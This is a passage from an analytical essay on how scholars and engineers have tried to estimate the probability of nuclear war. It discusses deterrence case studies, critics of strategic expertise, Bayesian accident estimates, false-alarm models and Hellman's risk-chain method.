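These studies showed that leaders under stress can make disastrous mistakes, but not how often they do. Lebow and Stein worked mainly on failures of deterrence, which are easier to identify because they lead to crises and wars. Lieberman (2014), in *Author's Response to H-Diplo*, objected that this selection misses the times when leaders under similar pressure held back. An estimate of the probability of war has to include those times too. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, for example, was under strong pressure to confront Israel between 1956 and 1967 but for most of that time did not. In Lieberman's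 account, Egypt's leaders also learned from their defeats and planned a more limited attack in 1973.

### Fifty-eight crises or ten

Huth and Russett had tried to include both kinds. They looked for crises in which one state threatened to attack another and a third state threatened to defend the target. They counted the defender's threat as a success in 34 of the 58 cases (59%) on their revised list. Lebow and Stein (1990) re-examined the cases in *Deterrence*. They accepted only ten as genuine and at most two of those as successes, according to Fearon's *Selection Effects and Deterrence* (2002).

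Huth and Russett agreed with Lebow and Stein on what deterrence was, but not on how to tell whether a government had meant to attack. Huth and Russett relied on observable behaviour, such as threats and troop movements. Lebow and Stein thought that governments moved troops for many reasons, so they wanted documents and other evidence of a serious intention to attack.

Huth and Russett disagreed with Lebow and Stein about the Soviet pressure on Turkey in 1946. Moscow wanted a share in controlling the straits between the Black Sea and the Mediterranean, and the United States backed Turkey's refusal. In *Testing Deterrence Theory*, their reply to Lebow and Stein, Huth and Russett (1990) explained that they had used British intelligence reports of Soviet military movements that March. The movements and Moscow's verbal threats were consistent with a possible attack. Because no attack came and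 Turkey kept the straits, the case was a success for deterrence under their rules. Lebow and Stein found no evidence that the Soviets had planned an attack, and without such a plan American threats could not have prevented one. They cited two historians who described the pressure as purely diplomatic and thought that Turkey had understood it that way.

Removing Turkey from the longer list leaves 33 successes in 57 cases and lowers the rate only from 59% to 58%. Adding Turkey as a success to Lebow and Stein's list makes it three in eleven and raises the rate from 20% to 27%. Most of the gap between 59% and 20% arises because Lebow and Stein applied the same demand for evidence of intention to every case and discarded more than forty.

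Fearon suggested that a deterrent threat could work even if nobody had planned an attack. Governments threaten each other partly to win concessions, and a state that expects to get what it wants by pressure has no reason to prepare an invasion. On this view, American support could have succeeded in 1946 by making it safe for Turkey to refuse concessions. But it is hard to know what Turkey would have conceded without that support.

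Scholars also disagreed about which act a threat was supposed to prevent. Alexander George and Richard Smoke, who wrote an early study of American deterrence, called the Berlin blockade of 1948 a failure of deterrence because the United States had not prevented it. Huth and Russett called it a success because they were asking whether deterrence had prevented the use of military force. For the same reason, they left out the Cuban missile crisis, in which the United States had tried to keep the Soviets from placing missiles on the island. Their data therefore lacked the crisis that mattered most to estimates of nuclear war. A later study, *Conceptual and selection bias issues in deterrence*, added compromise as an outcome between success and failure.

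Fearon's main objection applied to both lists. Governments choose whether to start a crisis, and a rival's reputation affects that choice. Suppose a hundred governments are tempted to challenge a defender. If they expect him to fight, perhaps only the twenty most determined will go ahead, and his threats during the crisis may stop just two of them. If they expect him to give way, all hundred may challenge him, and seventy may withdraw when he unexpectedly mobilises his army. The first defender's threats work in only 10% of his crises and the second's in 70%, even though the first suffers fewer attacks (eighteen rather than thirty).

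Fearon found cases that fit this reasoning. In 1914 Austria's leaders already expected Serbia to fight, so Serbia's mobilisation did not stop them. In 1903 Germany did not expect the United States to defend Venezuela, and it accepted arbitration after an American fleet gathered in the Caribbean. So a superpower that everyone expected to retaliate might prevent most crises but fail in many of the few that occurred. Neither 59% nor 20% could be read as the chance that deterrence between the superpowers would hold.

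### Hawks, Doves, and Owls

Harvard's Avoiding Nuclear War project brought competing theories together in *Hawks, Doves, and Owls* (1985), edited by Graham Allison, Albert Carnesale and Joseph Nye. Hawks, doves and owls could agree on the facts about a weapon and still give opposite advice about it. From late 1983, for example, the United States stationed Pershing II missiles in West Germany that could hit targets in the western Soviet Union within about ten minutes. The table shows how each theory applies to these missiles.

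| Group | Main cause of war | What the missiles would do | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawks | Weakness that tempts an aggressor | Strengthen a threat that Moscow might otherwise doubt | Deploy them |
| Doves | Threats that provoke a frightened opponent | Look like preparation for a first strike | Remove them |
| Owls | Mistakes and loss of control | Leave Soviet leaders too little time to check an alarm | Put more warning time ahead of more firepower |

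The editors drew on all three theories in a list of dos and don'ts. According to a reviewer in The New York Review of Books, it included keeping a credible deterrent, not provoking the Soviet Union and expecting the unexpected. Each item is sensible, but the first two can conflict, because a missile that makes a deterrent more credible can also provoke the other side. The reviewer complained that the book did not explain when a nuclear force stopped being credible or how much modernisation would upset deterrence.

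The specialists also disagreed about how justified the owls' fears were. Paul Bracken of Yale wrote in the book that better technology and organisation had made war by technical accident almost inconceivable. He was more worried that one side would sink a ship or submarine after wrongly concluding that a larger attack had begun. The journalist Daniel Ford, who had interviewed people in the American command system, thought the system was much less reliable. A general at NORAD's headquarters had shown him the direct telephone to the White House, but when the general picked it up, nobody was at the other end.

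Evidence about the Soviet side was scarcer still. Stephen Meyer, who advised the CIA and the Pentagon, pointed out that there were no Soviet memoirs on nuclear policy and no former officials who talked freely. He had to use Soviet forces and diplomacy to infer what Soviet leaders expected. Soviet bombers were not on alert, and most of the armed forces were not ready to fight immediately. Meyer concluded that Soviet leaders expected a nuclear war, if it came, to grow out of a major crisis or a conventional war, though they still feared a surprise attack.

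The reviewer had a more basic doubt about learning from cases. He had been among the British defence officials who met on the morning of 28 October 1962 and learned from the radio that Khrushchev had agreed to remove his missiles. They had no plans for what to do if he refused. The reviewer thought that Suez, Cuba, Korea and the Falklands had developed so differently that no textbook drawn from past crises could guide leaders through the next one. This is too strong if it means that crises have nothing in common, since Jervis and Lebow had found similar mistakes in many of them. But the differences make it hard to turn a count of past outcomes into odds for a new crisis.

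### Educated opinion

In 1989 a committee of the US National Research Council assessed how behavioural and social science could help prevent nuclear war. The psychologist Philip Tetlock edited the resulting volume, *Behavior, Society, and Nuclear War*, with Jervis and three others. Its contributors reviewed research on decisions in crises, public opinion, security negotiations and the causes of war between great powers. According to the book's abstract, much of the supposed expert knowledge about nuclear war "cannot be defended as more than educated opinion", because too little was known about how such a war might begin or how anyone could prevent it.

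This was a striking admission from a project that included some of the people with the best claim to such knowledge. Scholars still had good evidence on some points, such as that leaders misread warnings, but they could not say how often a misreading would lead to nuclear war. The political scientists Robert Dahl and Philip Green took a harsher view of claims to nuclear expertise. Educated opinion might still be better than a guess, and in 1988 the committee assisted research that collected forecasts from experts. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) later described this research.

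Later analysts of nuclear risk also had few tested theories to draw on. Jane Booker, who has written on the use of expert judgement, describes the failure of nuclear deterrence as a problem with little data, for which theories of how nations behave have not been sufficiently validated. Analysts therefore rely heavily on experts. But if those experts are political scientists, their judgements may rest on the same theories.

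## The view that nobody was an expert

The National Research Council's contributors thought most supposed expertise on nuclear war was educated opinion. Other critics went further and denied that anyone was an expert on its probability. Some thought nobody could know the probability. Others accused the strategists of passing off politics as science. Still others held that no group knew enough, or had the right, to decide for everyone else how much risk to run. Someone can accept any one of these claims and reject the others.

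### Whether the probability meant anything

The mathematician Anatol Rapoport criticised the strategists with a good understanding of their tools. Zagare (2017), in *Explaining the Long Peace*, ranks him among the most prominent game theorists of his time. In his 1964 book *Strategy and Conscience*, Rapoport argued that a probability has a clear meaning when it summarises how often something happens in many similar trials. There had been no such trials of nuclear war between the superpowers. On his view, a strategist who gave a probability for such a war was reporting his own state of mind, and any calculation based on that figure was no more reliable.

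People still make this argument. Modern Diplomacy's *Assessing the Risks of Unintentional Nuclear War* (2025) calls the odds incalculable because there are no past nuclear wars to count. Brookings' *How not to estimate the likelihood of nuclear war* describes an exchange in which Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, said that nuclear strikes were too rare for a probability to mean anything. Seth Baum replied that this objection applied only to probabilities based on frequencies.

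A subjective probability can be defined without a frequency. An interviewer can ask someone which is more likely, a nuclear war within ten years or drawing a red ball on a single draw from an urn of 100 balls. If she chooses the war when five balls are red and the red ball when twenty are, her probability is between 5% and 20%, and more questions will narrow the range. Her answer has a definite meaning even if no nuclear war ever happens.

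Her answers must also be consistent with each other. In *Wiblin, Probability, and Nuclear War*, Wiblin argues that asking several probability questions at once is the quickest way to show the mistake in saying that an unprecedented event must have a 50–50 chance because nobody can know its probability. For example, someone who gives even odds of war in the next fifty years, and even odds in the fifty after that if the first fifty are peaceful, must put the chance of war over the century at 75%.

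Consistency alone does not make a number better than a guess, because a person can be consistent and badly wrong. It also has to respond to evidence. Bayes' rule gives the size of the response:

odds after the evidence = odds before × how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true

Suppose two analysts put the chance of a Soviet attack this year at 1% and 30%. They then learn of troop movements that both consider four times as likely if an attack is coming. Using Bayes' rule, the first analyst raises the estimate to about 4% and the second to about 63%. Both have used the evidence correctly, but they still disagree, and the figure of four times was also their judgement. With plenty of evidence their estimates would converge, but there was very little evidence on nuclear war.

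Hellman gets more out of the available evidence by looking separately at the steps that could lead to a war, some of which have happened. It also helps if a forecaster gives reasons and a range. But Scouras warns that people are bad at choosing a range they can be 90% confident contains the right answer.

Rapoport himself didn't think that war was unpredictable in principle. In a lecture at Hiroshima, Rapoport (1978), in *Three Modes of Conflict*, recalled Richardson's view that wars were like the weather, which is predictable to a degree that depends on our observations and theories. Richardson had modelled an arms race in which each side reacts to the other's weapons but feels the burden of its own. If *x* and *y* are the two sides' levels of armament, the rates at which they change are

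dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here *k* and *l* measure how strongly each side reacts to the other, *a* and *b* measure how much cost restrains each side, and *g* and *h* measure each side's standing grievances. If *kl* is greater than *ab*, the system is unstable, and the two sides either arm without limit or disarm completely. The equations almost exactly matched the combined military budgets of the main European rivals from 1908 to 1914. They also implied that if those budgets had been £5 million lower, the powers would have moved towards disarmament. Rapoport said nobody could take this conclusion entirely seriously.

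The model's close fit to one arms race is weak evidence that it will fit the next, but researchers could test it on other countries' budgets. Rapoport was right that a probability of nuclear war describes somebody's belief, but that doesn't make every such belief equally good.

### Politics inside the calculations

Even people close to the armed forces worried about how much the strategists' results depended on their own choices. An article published by the U.S. Naval Institute (1964) pointed out that dozens of variables affected how large a nuclear force the country needed. Analysts had to decide which ones to include and what probabilities to give them.

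In January of the same year, in *Social Scientists and Nuclear Deterrence*, Green accused the strategists of making such choices to suit policies they already supported. He expanded the argument in his book *Deadly Logic* (1966). One of his main examples was a RAND civil defence study, led by Kahn, which concluded that the United States could recover from a nuclear war if it prepared properly.

| Step in Kahn's argument | Green's objection |
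|---|---|
| Assume the size of the attack | The estimates were already out of date |
| Assume the number of deaths, which Kahn put at anywhere from 2 to 90 million | Kahn gave no principle for choosing one figure over another |
| Assume that the surviving parts of the economy would keep working | The parts of an industrial economy depend on one another |
| Show that the country could cope with radioactivity, destruction and casualties, each taken separately | A war would bring all of them at once |

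Kahn had admitted the last problem himself, writing that "we did not look at the interaction among the effects we did study". Green thought this admission ruined the study. The omission certainly weakened its conclusion. A country with an 80% chance of coping with each of four independent problems would have only a 41% chance of coping with all four, and a lower chance if each problem made the others worse.

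The political assumption lay in which alternatives Kahn chose to study. He took shelters seriously but, in Green's view, dismissed disarmament without studying it. Kahn also wanted the United States to be able to threaten a first strike in defence of its allies, and the threat was more believable if Americans could survive the retaliation. He expected this to deter Soviet aggression. Green expected the Soviets to respond with a new weapon that would make both sides less secure. Shelters could therefore make war more or less likely, depending on how Moscow reacted, and the study could not show which.

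A Hudson Institute paper quotes Kahn defending his use of numbers. He said that people were right to be suspicious of calculations, but that analysis without numbers was no less misleading. He thought numbers were the only way to communicate even an intuition accurately, and he hedged his own with words such as "might" and "about". Kent's trouble with "serious possibility" supports Kahn's point about communication. But communicating the numbers clearly doesn't answer Green's complaint that they had no good source.

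Wohlstetter replied that critics were attacking the wrong work. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, he said that Blackett complained about game theory but knew nothing of RAND's study of where to base bombers, or of the later study on protecting missiles and bombers. These studies dealt with real forces, so the charge of empty theorising does not fit them well. Green himself had made an exception for classified material when he wrote that any competent intellectual could follow the strategic debate. But if the strategists' best work was secret, the public had no way to check its quality and had to take it on trust.

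Another of Green's examples bears more directly on how a nuclear war might develop. Schelling had asked pairs of people to divide $100 into two piles without consulting each other. If their divisions matched, they kept the money; otherwise they got nothing. Most chose 50–50. Schelling suggested that the superpowers might likewise settle on an obvious limit without discussing it, such as not using nuclear weapons in a small war. Green objected that the players shared a culture and had no quarrel. When the psychologist Morton Deutsch created something like real hostility between players, he came to the opposite conclusion about how likely such understandings were.

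Schelling tried his puzzles informally and described his sample as unscientific. The results show that people can coordinate without talking, but not how often enemies at war would do so. In a new preface to *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) conceded that he had been mistaken to hope game theorists would turn to practical problems.

The critics made mistakes too. According to a reviewer in The New York Review of Books, Rapoport accused the strategists of treating international politics as a zero-sum game, in which whatever one side gains the other loses. The charge was unfair to Schelling, who wrote mainly about interests that enemies share. Green acknowledged that all the strategists regarded war as a game that both sides could lose.

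Some critics also made confident claims about what would cause nuclear war. *The Nuclear Seduction* (Schwartz and Derber, 1989) argued that experts had turned a political danger into a technical one. Schwartz and Derber thought that the risk came mainly from superpower interventions in the Third World, and that even a 90% cut in arsenals would not change it much. Their argument usefully challenged a debate that had concentrated on weapons, but it was also a judgement about what made war more or less likely, and it needed the same kind of evidence that the strategists lacked.

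### Dahl's case against guardians

Robert Dahl, a theorist of democracy at Yale, asked who was entitled to make these judgements for the public. In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985) he compared the small group that decided American nuclear policy to the guardians in Plato's *Republic*, who rule because they know best. His argument against giving anyone that role runs roughly as follows:

1. A good decision about nuclear weapons requires technical knowledge of what each choice might lead to, and moral judgement about which risks are worth taking.
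2. No specialist has more than part of the technical knowledge, and on matters such as Soviet intentions specialists also depend on judgement.
3. Training in weapons or strategy does not make people better at moral judgement.
4. So no group has the combined competence that would justify making it the public's guardian.
5. Everyone's interests deserve equal consideration, and adults are generally the best judges of their own.
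6. Without guardians who are clearly better qualified, citizens should have final control.

Steps 2 and 3 make factual claims about what experts know. Steps 5 and 6 are about democracy, and would keep much of their force even if those factual claims were false. Suppose an infallible forecaster knew that one policy carried a 1% annual chance of nuclear war, and that another carried only a 0.5% chance but added a 5% annual chance that an ally would fall under Soviet control. The second policy is better only if a nuclear war would be more than ten times as bad as losing the ally, and the forecaster's skill gives him no special authority to judge that.

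Someone could agree that nobody was an expert on the whole question and still reject the democratic conclusion, preferring to leave the question to officials because most voters knew even less. Dahl wanted ordinary citizens to become better informed and did not claim that they already understood missiles. In 1989 he proposed that about a thousand randomly chosen citizens spend a year deliberating on a difficult issue. They would have needed specialists to explain the technical parts. Even *Dissent*, which had published Green's attack, later published *Thinking About Nuclear Weapons*, which accepted that the public needed experts.

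Combining experts' estimates does not necessarily supply expertise that the individuals lack. The 2005 Lugar survey illustrates the problem, although it came after the Cold War and covered terrorism as well as war between states. Its 79 answers ranged from 0 to 100%. The senator's office highlighted the mean, 29%, but did not give the standard deviation, a measure of the answers' spread, which was about 26 percentage points.

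The respondents included diplomats, arms inspectors and intelligence specialists. Scouras doubts that any one of them was an expert on everything the question involved, yet each answered the whole question. The survey did not record their assumptions or reasoning, so a diplomat could not use what an arms inspector knew to correct his own answer. Averaging the answers can cancel out some random errors, but it does not let the respondents learn from one another.

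Experts who did talk to each other could also share a mistake. Benoît Pelopidas, a political scientist at Sciences Po in Paris, thinks they have underestimated luck. In "The Unbearable Lightness of Luck" (2017), he counts the avoidance of a nuclear explosion as lucky if it did not depend on anyone's control over the weapons, or if it happened because some form of control failed. Many experts admit that luck mattered in the Cuban missile crisis, but Pelopidas argues that they still draw lessons from it as if good management explained the outcome, and so become overconfident that leaders can manage the next crisis. Ward Wilson had similarly suggested, in a 2013 post on Arms Control Wonk, that a strong theory and a strong fear of nuclear war both encouraged people to notice only the successes of deterrence.

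Pelopidas's argument is a good reason to distrust narrow estimates, but it does not provide a better one. Calling an outcome lucky requires judging what would otherwise have happened, such as whether Savitsky, on the Soviet submarine, would really have fired. Exaggerating the role of luck would lead someone to overestimate the danger, just as ignoring it would lead an expert to underestimate it.

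### Acting without an estimate

Governments had to make policy while these arguments continued. Scouras notes that they seldom consider the likelihood of nuclear war explicitly, but that their unstated assumptions about it strongly influence their decisions. Fear that deterrence might fail motivated arms-control treaties and led President Ronald Reagan to propose a missile defence in 1983.

For much of the 1960s the US Strategic Air Command kept some bombers in the air with hydrogen bombs on board, so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all. It stopped the flights after the crash at Thule in 1968. Suppose the flights reduced the annual chance of a Soviet surprise attack by a tenth, but added one chance in 10,000 a year of an accidental war that would be just as bad. They would then have made the country safer only if the annual chance of a surprise attack without them was above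 0.1%. Anyone who ordered or cancelled the flights for the sake of safety was implicitly judging whether the chance was above that level.

Some decisions did not depend on the probability of war. The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 was cheap and made misunderstandings easier to clear up, so it was worth having whether the risk of war was 0.1% or 10% a year. But many other decisions, like the one to fly the bombers, meant accepting more of one danger to reduce another. Green was content to leave judgements about how much a nuclear power would tolerate in a crisis partly to the "inspired guesswork of statesmen", but Kennedy and Bundy had guessed very differently about the same crisis. A president who refused to put a number on the chance of a surprise attack still had to decide whether the bombers would fly, and his critics had no stated estimate to challenge.

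## Whether the question could be divided among specialists

Dahl argued that no specialist knew more than part of what a good decision about nuclear weapons required. His argument leaves open whether several specialists could have estimated the probability of nuclear war together, with each handling one part. Probabilistic risk assessment divides the work this way, since engineers can get the probability of each step from whoever knows it best. A bomb designer, a radar officer and a specialist in Soviet politics might together have produced a figure that none of them could have defended alone.

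### A rate from zero explosions

The best case for dividing the work is Iklé's *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation* (1958), a classified RAND study. Fred Iklé, a sociologist, worked with Gerald Aronson, a psychiatrist who considered why someone with access to a weapon might set it off, and Albert Madansky, a young statistician who worked on the probability. Seven weeks before the study appeared, a briefing officer assured President Eisenhower that the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion "approaches zero", according to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014).

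No nuclear weapon had ever exploded by accident, so anyone who equated the probability with the observed frequency would have put it at zero until one did. Madansky turned to Bayesian statistics for this reason, according to Chicago Booth's *Albert Madansky Professor Emeritus Obituary*. An analyst can weight possible rates by how plausible each seems, then use Bayes' rule to adjust the weights to the record. A record with no explosions counts heavily against high rates but can't rule out low ones, so the estimate falls without reaching zero.

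Parts of Madansky's report of about 200 pages remain redacted, but a small example shows how the step works. In 1962 Goldstein and Miller mentioned fifty known weapons failures, none of which had caused a nuclear explosion. Suppose an analyst's starting belief about such failures is worth as much as having already seen one explosion in *m* of them. After *n* more failures without an explosion, her average estimate of the chance that a failure causes one is

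1 / (m + n)

An analyst who knows nothing about bombs and treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible has an *m* of 2, while one who has studied the components might have an *m* of 10,000.

| Starting belief | Estimate before the record | Estimate after 50 failures | Chance of an explosion in the next 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows nothing (m = 2) | 50% | 1.9% | 50% |
| Has studied the components (m = 10,000) | 0.01% | 0.00995% | 0.5% |

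Both analysts used the same record correctly, yet their forecasts differ a hundredfold. Fifty failures overturn the first analyst's belief but hardly affect the second's. The choice between the forecasts therefore depends almost entirely on whether the second analyst's knowledge of the components is sound. Madansky studied each component of the bomb to see where an accident might begin.

The record was also less reassuring than it looked, and a statistician needed a weapons engineer to tell him why. With older bombs, the crew kept the nuclear material apart from the explosives until it was time to arm the weapon, but the new "sealed-pit" bombs had it built in. Much of the record in 1958 came from the older bombs, which could hardly have produced a nuclear explosion in a crash, so it provided little evidence about the bombs replacing them.

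### What the armed forces adopted

Iklé (2005) writes in *We Were Lucky After Hiroshima* that American weapons had no safety locks until 1957, and that an airman might have been alone with a weapon. He recommended locks on the weapons, sensors that would keep a weapon from firing until it had gone through the conditions of real use, and a rule that two people always be in charge of critical controls. He says General Curtis LeMay heard about the study and ordered the Air Force to carry out every recommendation.

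The documents suggest a slower process. SAC's commander was citing a "Two-Man Policy" on his bombers by February 1959, which supports Iklé. But according to the National Security Archive, Sandia, the laboratory that engineered much of the weapons' safety equipment, was still recommending both a two-man rule and coded controls in October 1961. Sandia's engineers also developed the sensors, which closed a missile warhead's last circuits only during launch. When the engineers called these devices "goofproofers", Air Force officers bluntly replied that the Air Force had no "goof off" personnel.

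Even an installed lock might not work as intended. McNamara had coded locks put on the Minuteman missiles and considered them essential. Decades later Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, told him that everyone had known the combination. *How likely is a failure of nuclear deterrence?* reproduces Blair's account, in which McNamara answers that he is "shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged". The Air Force has disputed part of the story. If Blair was right, a specialist who calculated the chance of an unauthorised launch from the lock's design would have been badly wrong, and a launch officer could have corrected him.

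The weapons laboratories later set numerical standards. A 1959 Sandia survey put the risk of a spontaneous detonation, excluding human error, at one in a hundred million. In the late 1960s a safety review required that the annual risk be at most one in a million for an arsenal of at least ten thousand weapons. This meant one in ten billion per weapon, far too low for any record of accidents to confirm. By the mid-1970s Sandia's experts had found that they could not calculate how unsafe a weapon was in certain fires and crashes. William Stevens, who worked on weapon safety there for some thirty years, later wrote that the risks "cannot ever be really known".

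The specialists still succeeded in making an explosion less likely, and Weaver, in *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, confirms that no accidental or unauthorised nuclear detonation has ever occurred. But their estimates covered only the explosion itself. The 1959 survey warned that an accident "might be mistaken for the opening round of an unannounced nuclear war", and the engineers could not work out how likely that mistake was from what they knew about switches and explosives.

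### Models of false warning

In the 1980s a few researchers tried to extend the calculation from an equipment failure to a decision to fire. They started with the conferences that NORAD's officers held when sensors suggested a possible missile attack. There were 78 of these in 1979 and 255 in 1983.

Linn Sennott, an American mathematician, was interested in alarms that overlap. One false alarm may look doubtful, but a second that arrives before anyone has explained the first can look like confirmation. Suppose alarms arrive independently at a rate of *a* per year and each takes *d* years to resolve. The number that arrive while another is still open is then roughly

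a × a × d per year

If each alarm takes ten minutes to resolve, two alarms would overlap about once every nine years at the 1979 rate and more than once a year at the 1983 rate. The formula squares the alarm rate, so a roughly threefold rise in alarms produces about ten times as many overlaps. An officer who thought of the alarms as a nuisance that had tripled would have missed the larger rise in overlaps.

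Sennott joined the political scientist Michael Wallace and the computer scientist Brian Crissey in the 1986 study that found an even chance of a sufficiently severe false alarm during a lengthy crisis. A simple calculation shows how a figure like theirs can arise. If severe alarms arrive at random at a rate of *s* per year, the chance of at least one in a crisis lasting *T* years is

1 − e^(−sT)

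In a 1980 report, Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater counted four false alarms in eighteen months that led to orders raising the readiness of bomber or missile crews. At that rate, the chance of at least one such alarm is 20% in a one-month crisis and 49% in a three-month crisis.

How much such alarms add to the risk of war depends on how likely the superpowers are to launch on warning. Wallace, Crissey and Sennott thought that shorter missile flight times were pushing both governments towards such a policy. Given a 50% chance of a severe alarm, the chance of war is 25% if leaders would launch in response to half of such alarms, but 0.05% if they would launch in response to one in a thousand.

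The data also came from years with no crisis like that of 1962. Wallace and his colleagues had good evidence of how often the machinery failed in ordinary times, but nobody had measured the rate in a crisis, so they had to apply the peacetime figure. In a crisis both sides move more forces and watch each other more closely, so the peacetime alarm rate may be too low, though officers may also take more care over each alarm.

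### Hellman's chain

Hellman explains the general method with the crash of a Concorde airliner in July 2000. A tyre hit debris on the runway and burst, pieces of it ruptured a fuel tank, the fuel caught fire, and the fire brought the aircraft down. No Concorde had crashed before, but its tyres had been failing at ten to a hundred times the rate of those on slower airliners, and more than a tenth of the failures had pierced a fuel tank. Before the crash, an analyst could have measured how often the first two steps happened and estimated the other two from fires on other aircraft.

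Hellman applied the same idea to nuclear war in a 2008 article, "Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence". He considered only one route to war, a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis.

| Link | Hellman's figure | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| An event that could set off such a crisis | 6% a year | Three in about fifty years |
| The event grows into a crisis like that of 1962 | 1 in 3 | One of the three did |
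| The crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon | 10% to 50% | Judgement |

Multiplying the links gives the annual probability of nuclear use by this route:

0.06 × 1/3 × 0.1 = 0.2%

0.06 × 1/3 × 0.5 = 1%

A further link, from the first use of a nuclear weapon to full-scale war, also has an estimated probability of 10% to 50%. Including that link lowers the range to between 0.02% and 0.5% a year. Hellman thought other routes brought the total to around 1%.

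The first two links contain less information than they seem to. If Hellman had counted six initiating events, the first figure would have doubled to 12% a year and the second would have halved to one in six. Their product would still have been 2% a year, because it depends only on there having been one Cuban missile crisis in fifty years. At the usual 95% confidence level, one event in fifty years is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.05% to 11% a year.

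Historians can keep counting crises, and another fifty years without one like Cuba would halve the estimate. The third link is harder to improve because it depends on what a few leaders and officers would do, and each crisis involves different people. Putting Bundy's estimate for Cuba, at most 1%, in the third link gives at most a 0.02% chance of nuclear use a year, a tenth of Hellman's lower figure. Kennedy's upper figure of 50% gives Hellman's 1%. Bundy and Kennedy sat in the same meetings, but these two results differ by a factor of at least fifty.

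Hellman has suggested ways to fill in such links. He thinks a 25% chance that the Soviet submarine near Cuba would have fired its torpedo is not unreasonable, since one of the two officers involved reportedly wanted to use it. In Kosovo in 1999, an American general gave an order that risked combat with Russian troops, and a British general refused it. Because one of the two thought the risk worth taking, Hellman offers 50% as a first estimate of the chance that the British general would have obeyed. Two people are a very small sample, and we know about these cases because somebody objected. We have no such accounts of the many officers who followed routine orders or never received dangerous ones.

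Hellman also proposes using war games that ended badly and failures of deterrence before the nuclear age, such as the start of the First World War. These are the closest equivalent to a Concorde analyst's data on other aircraft, but the resemblance is weaker. He points out that a reactor's cooling pump either works or has failed, whereas crises vary continuously in danger and people often cannot agree which of two was worse.

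By 2020 Hellman preferred a simpler argument for a first estimate. Scouras had warned him that a full risk analysis would need great care to avoid bias. Hellman (2020), in *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA*, reasons that 10% a year is almost surely too high and 0.1% seems too low, which leaves about 1%, or a range of roughly 0.3% to 3%. He rejects 0.1% because it would mean current policies could continue for about a thousand years before a full-scale nuclear war. Most of the roughly 1,000 people he informally polled agreed with both limits. This may be a sensible judgement, but it no longer divides the question among specialists, because it asks each person to judge the overall risk.

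### When the links depend on one another

Multiplying probabilities is correct only if each one takes account of the steps before it. If a burst tyre causes a leak on Concorde, the chance of fire must be estimated for leaks of that kind, and it may differ from the chance for leaks in general. Specialists who work separately can easily get this wrong, because each tends to report an average for ordinary conditions.

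False alarms show how much the connection between the parts of the question can matter. Suppose one week in fifty is a crisis week, when there are more alarms and leaders are more likely to believe them.

| | Calm week | Crisis week |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all weeks | 98% | 2% |
| Chance of a severe false alarm | 5% | 50% |
| Chance that leaders fire if there is one | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |

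A warning specialist who averages over all weeks reports that the chance of a severe alarm is 5.9%. A political specialist who does the same reports that the chance of leaders firing on one is 0.0298%. Someone who multiplies their answers gets

0.059 × 0.000298 ≈ 0.0018% a week, or about 0.09% a year

The right calculation keeps the two kinds of week apart:

(0.98 × 0.05 × 0.0001) + (0.02 × 0.5 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0105% a week, or about 0.55% a year

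The true risk is six times as high, although neither specialist made a mistake about his own subject. About 95% of it falls in the crisis weeks, which the averages don't show. The political specialist should have reported how often leaders would fire on the alarms that actually occur, which is 0.18% of the time. But to calculate that, he needs to know when the alarms occur, which is the other specialist's subject.

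Dependence can also reduce the risk. Officers who had sat through 255 conferences in a year may have been slower to believe the next alarm, and a leader frightened by a crisis may insist on more checks. Multiplying the averages would give the right answer if leaders in the example were equally ready to fire in crisis weeks and calm ones, but it would overstate the danger if they were less ready in a crisis. Nobody can tell from engineering data which of these possibilities is right.

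The same problem arises inside a bomb. In 1958 the Joint Chiefs took comfort from the "four separate control mechanisms" needed to detonate a sealed-pit weapon. If each failed independently in one accident out of a hundred, all four would fail once in a hundred million accidents. But one violent event can defeat several controls at once. When a bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in January 1961, the break-up pulled out safety pins and started the arming sequence in both of its hydrogen bombs. One switch, still set to "safe", kept the more dangerous of the two from exploding. Scientists at Los Alamos also worried that one accidental explosion might set off other weapons nearby, which they called POPCORN. An estimate that treated every weapon in a storage bunker as a separate risk would have missed that risk.

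### Routes missing from the list

An estimate can give the right probability for every step in a sequence of events and still miss the route by which war would come. An American listing possible routes in October 1962 would not have included a nuclear torpedo on a submarine near Cuba. Some routes were found only because someone looked for them. A safety review of the Polaris A-3, a submarine missile, found that a knowledgeable crew member could launch one by tampering with metal shields around its firing circuits. The Navy eventually had to spend millions of dollars on changes.

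If the estimates for the listed routes to nuclear war are right, omitting a route makes the total too low. Lundgren (2013), in *What Are the Odds?*, estimated the risk from three routes: a crisis that leads directly to nuclear war, an accident or misperception, and a conventional war that turns nuclear. Combining them with Bayes' theorem, he found that the expected probability of nuclear war over the previous sixty-six years was greater than 50%, or at least 1% a year. Adding other routes could only raise his figure. More pessimistic guesses about the three he included could also have raised it, and a reader can't tell the two effects apart from the total alone.

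Each route to war added to the list makes war easier to imagine, whether or not it adds much to the probability. Schelling complained in 1960 about the war in Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach*, which combined false alarms, misunderstandings, new nuclear states and two large countries that were planning to fight anyway. He wrote that a reader given all these ingredients may assume "a horrendous casserole no matter how they are mixed".

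### What a rough chain is good for

Defenders of the method reply that a chain is useful even if nobody believes its final number. Halving the probability of any one link halves the risk from that route, whatever the other probabilities are. The Concorde's owners could have seen that its tyres needed attention without estimating the chance of a crash. Iklé's coded locks made an unauthorised explosion less likely, whether the annual probability had been one in a thousand or one in a million.

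Engineers had reached a similar position on fault trees, diagrams that trace a failure back to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. Nuclear News, a magazine for the nuclear industry, explains that sparse data and unforeseen mishaps made the early trees' overall probabilities very unreliable, so engineers used them only to compare designs. A later RAND report applied simple fault trees to three routes to inadvertent nuclear war between the United States and Russia, to find ways to make each less likely.

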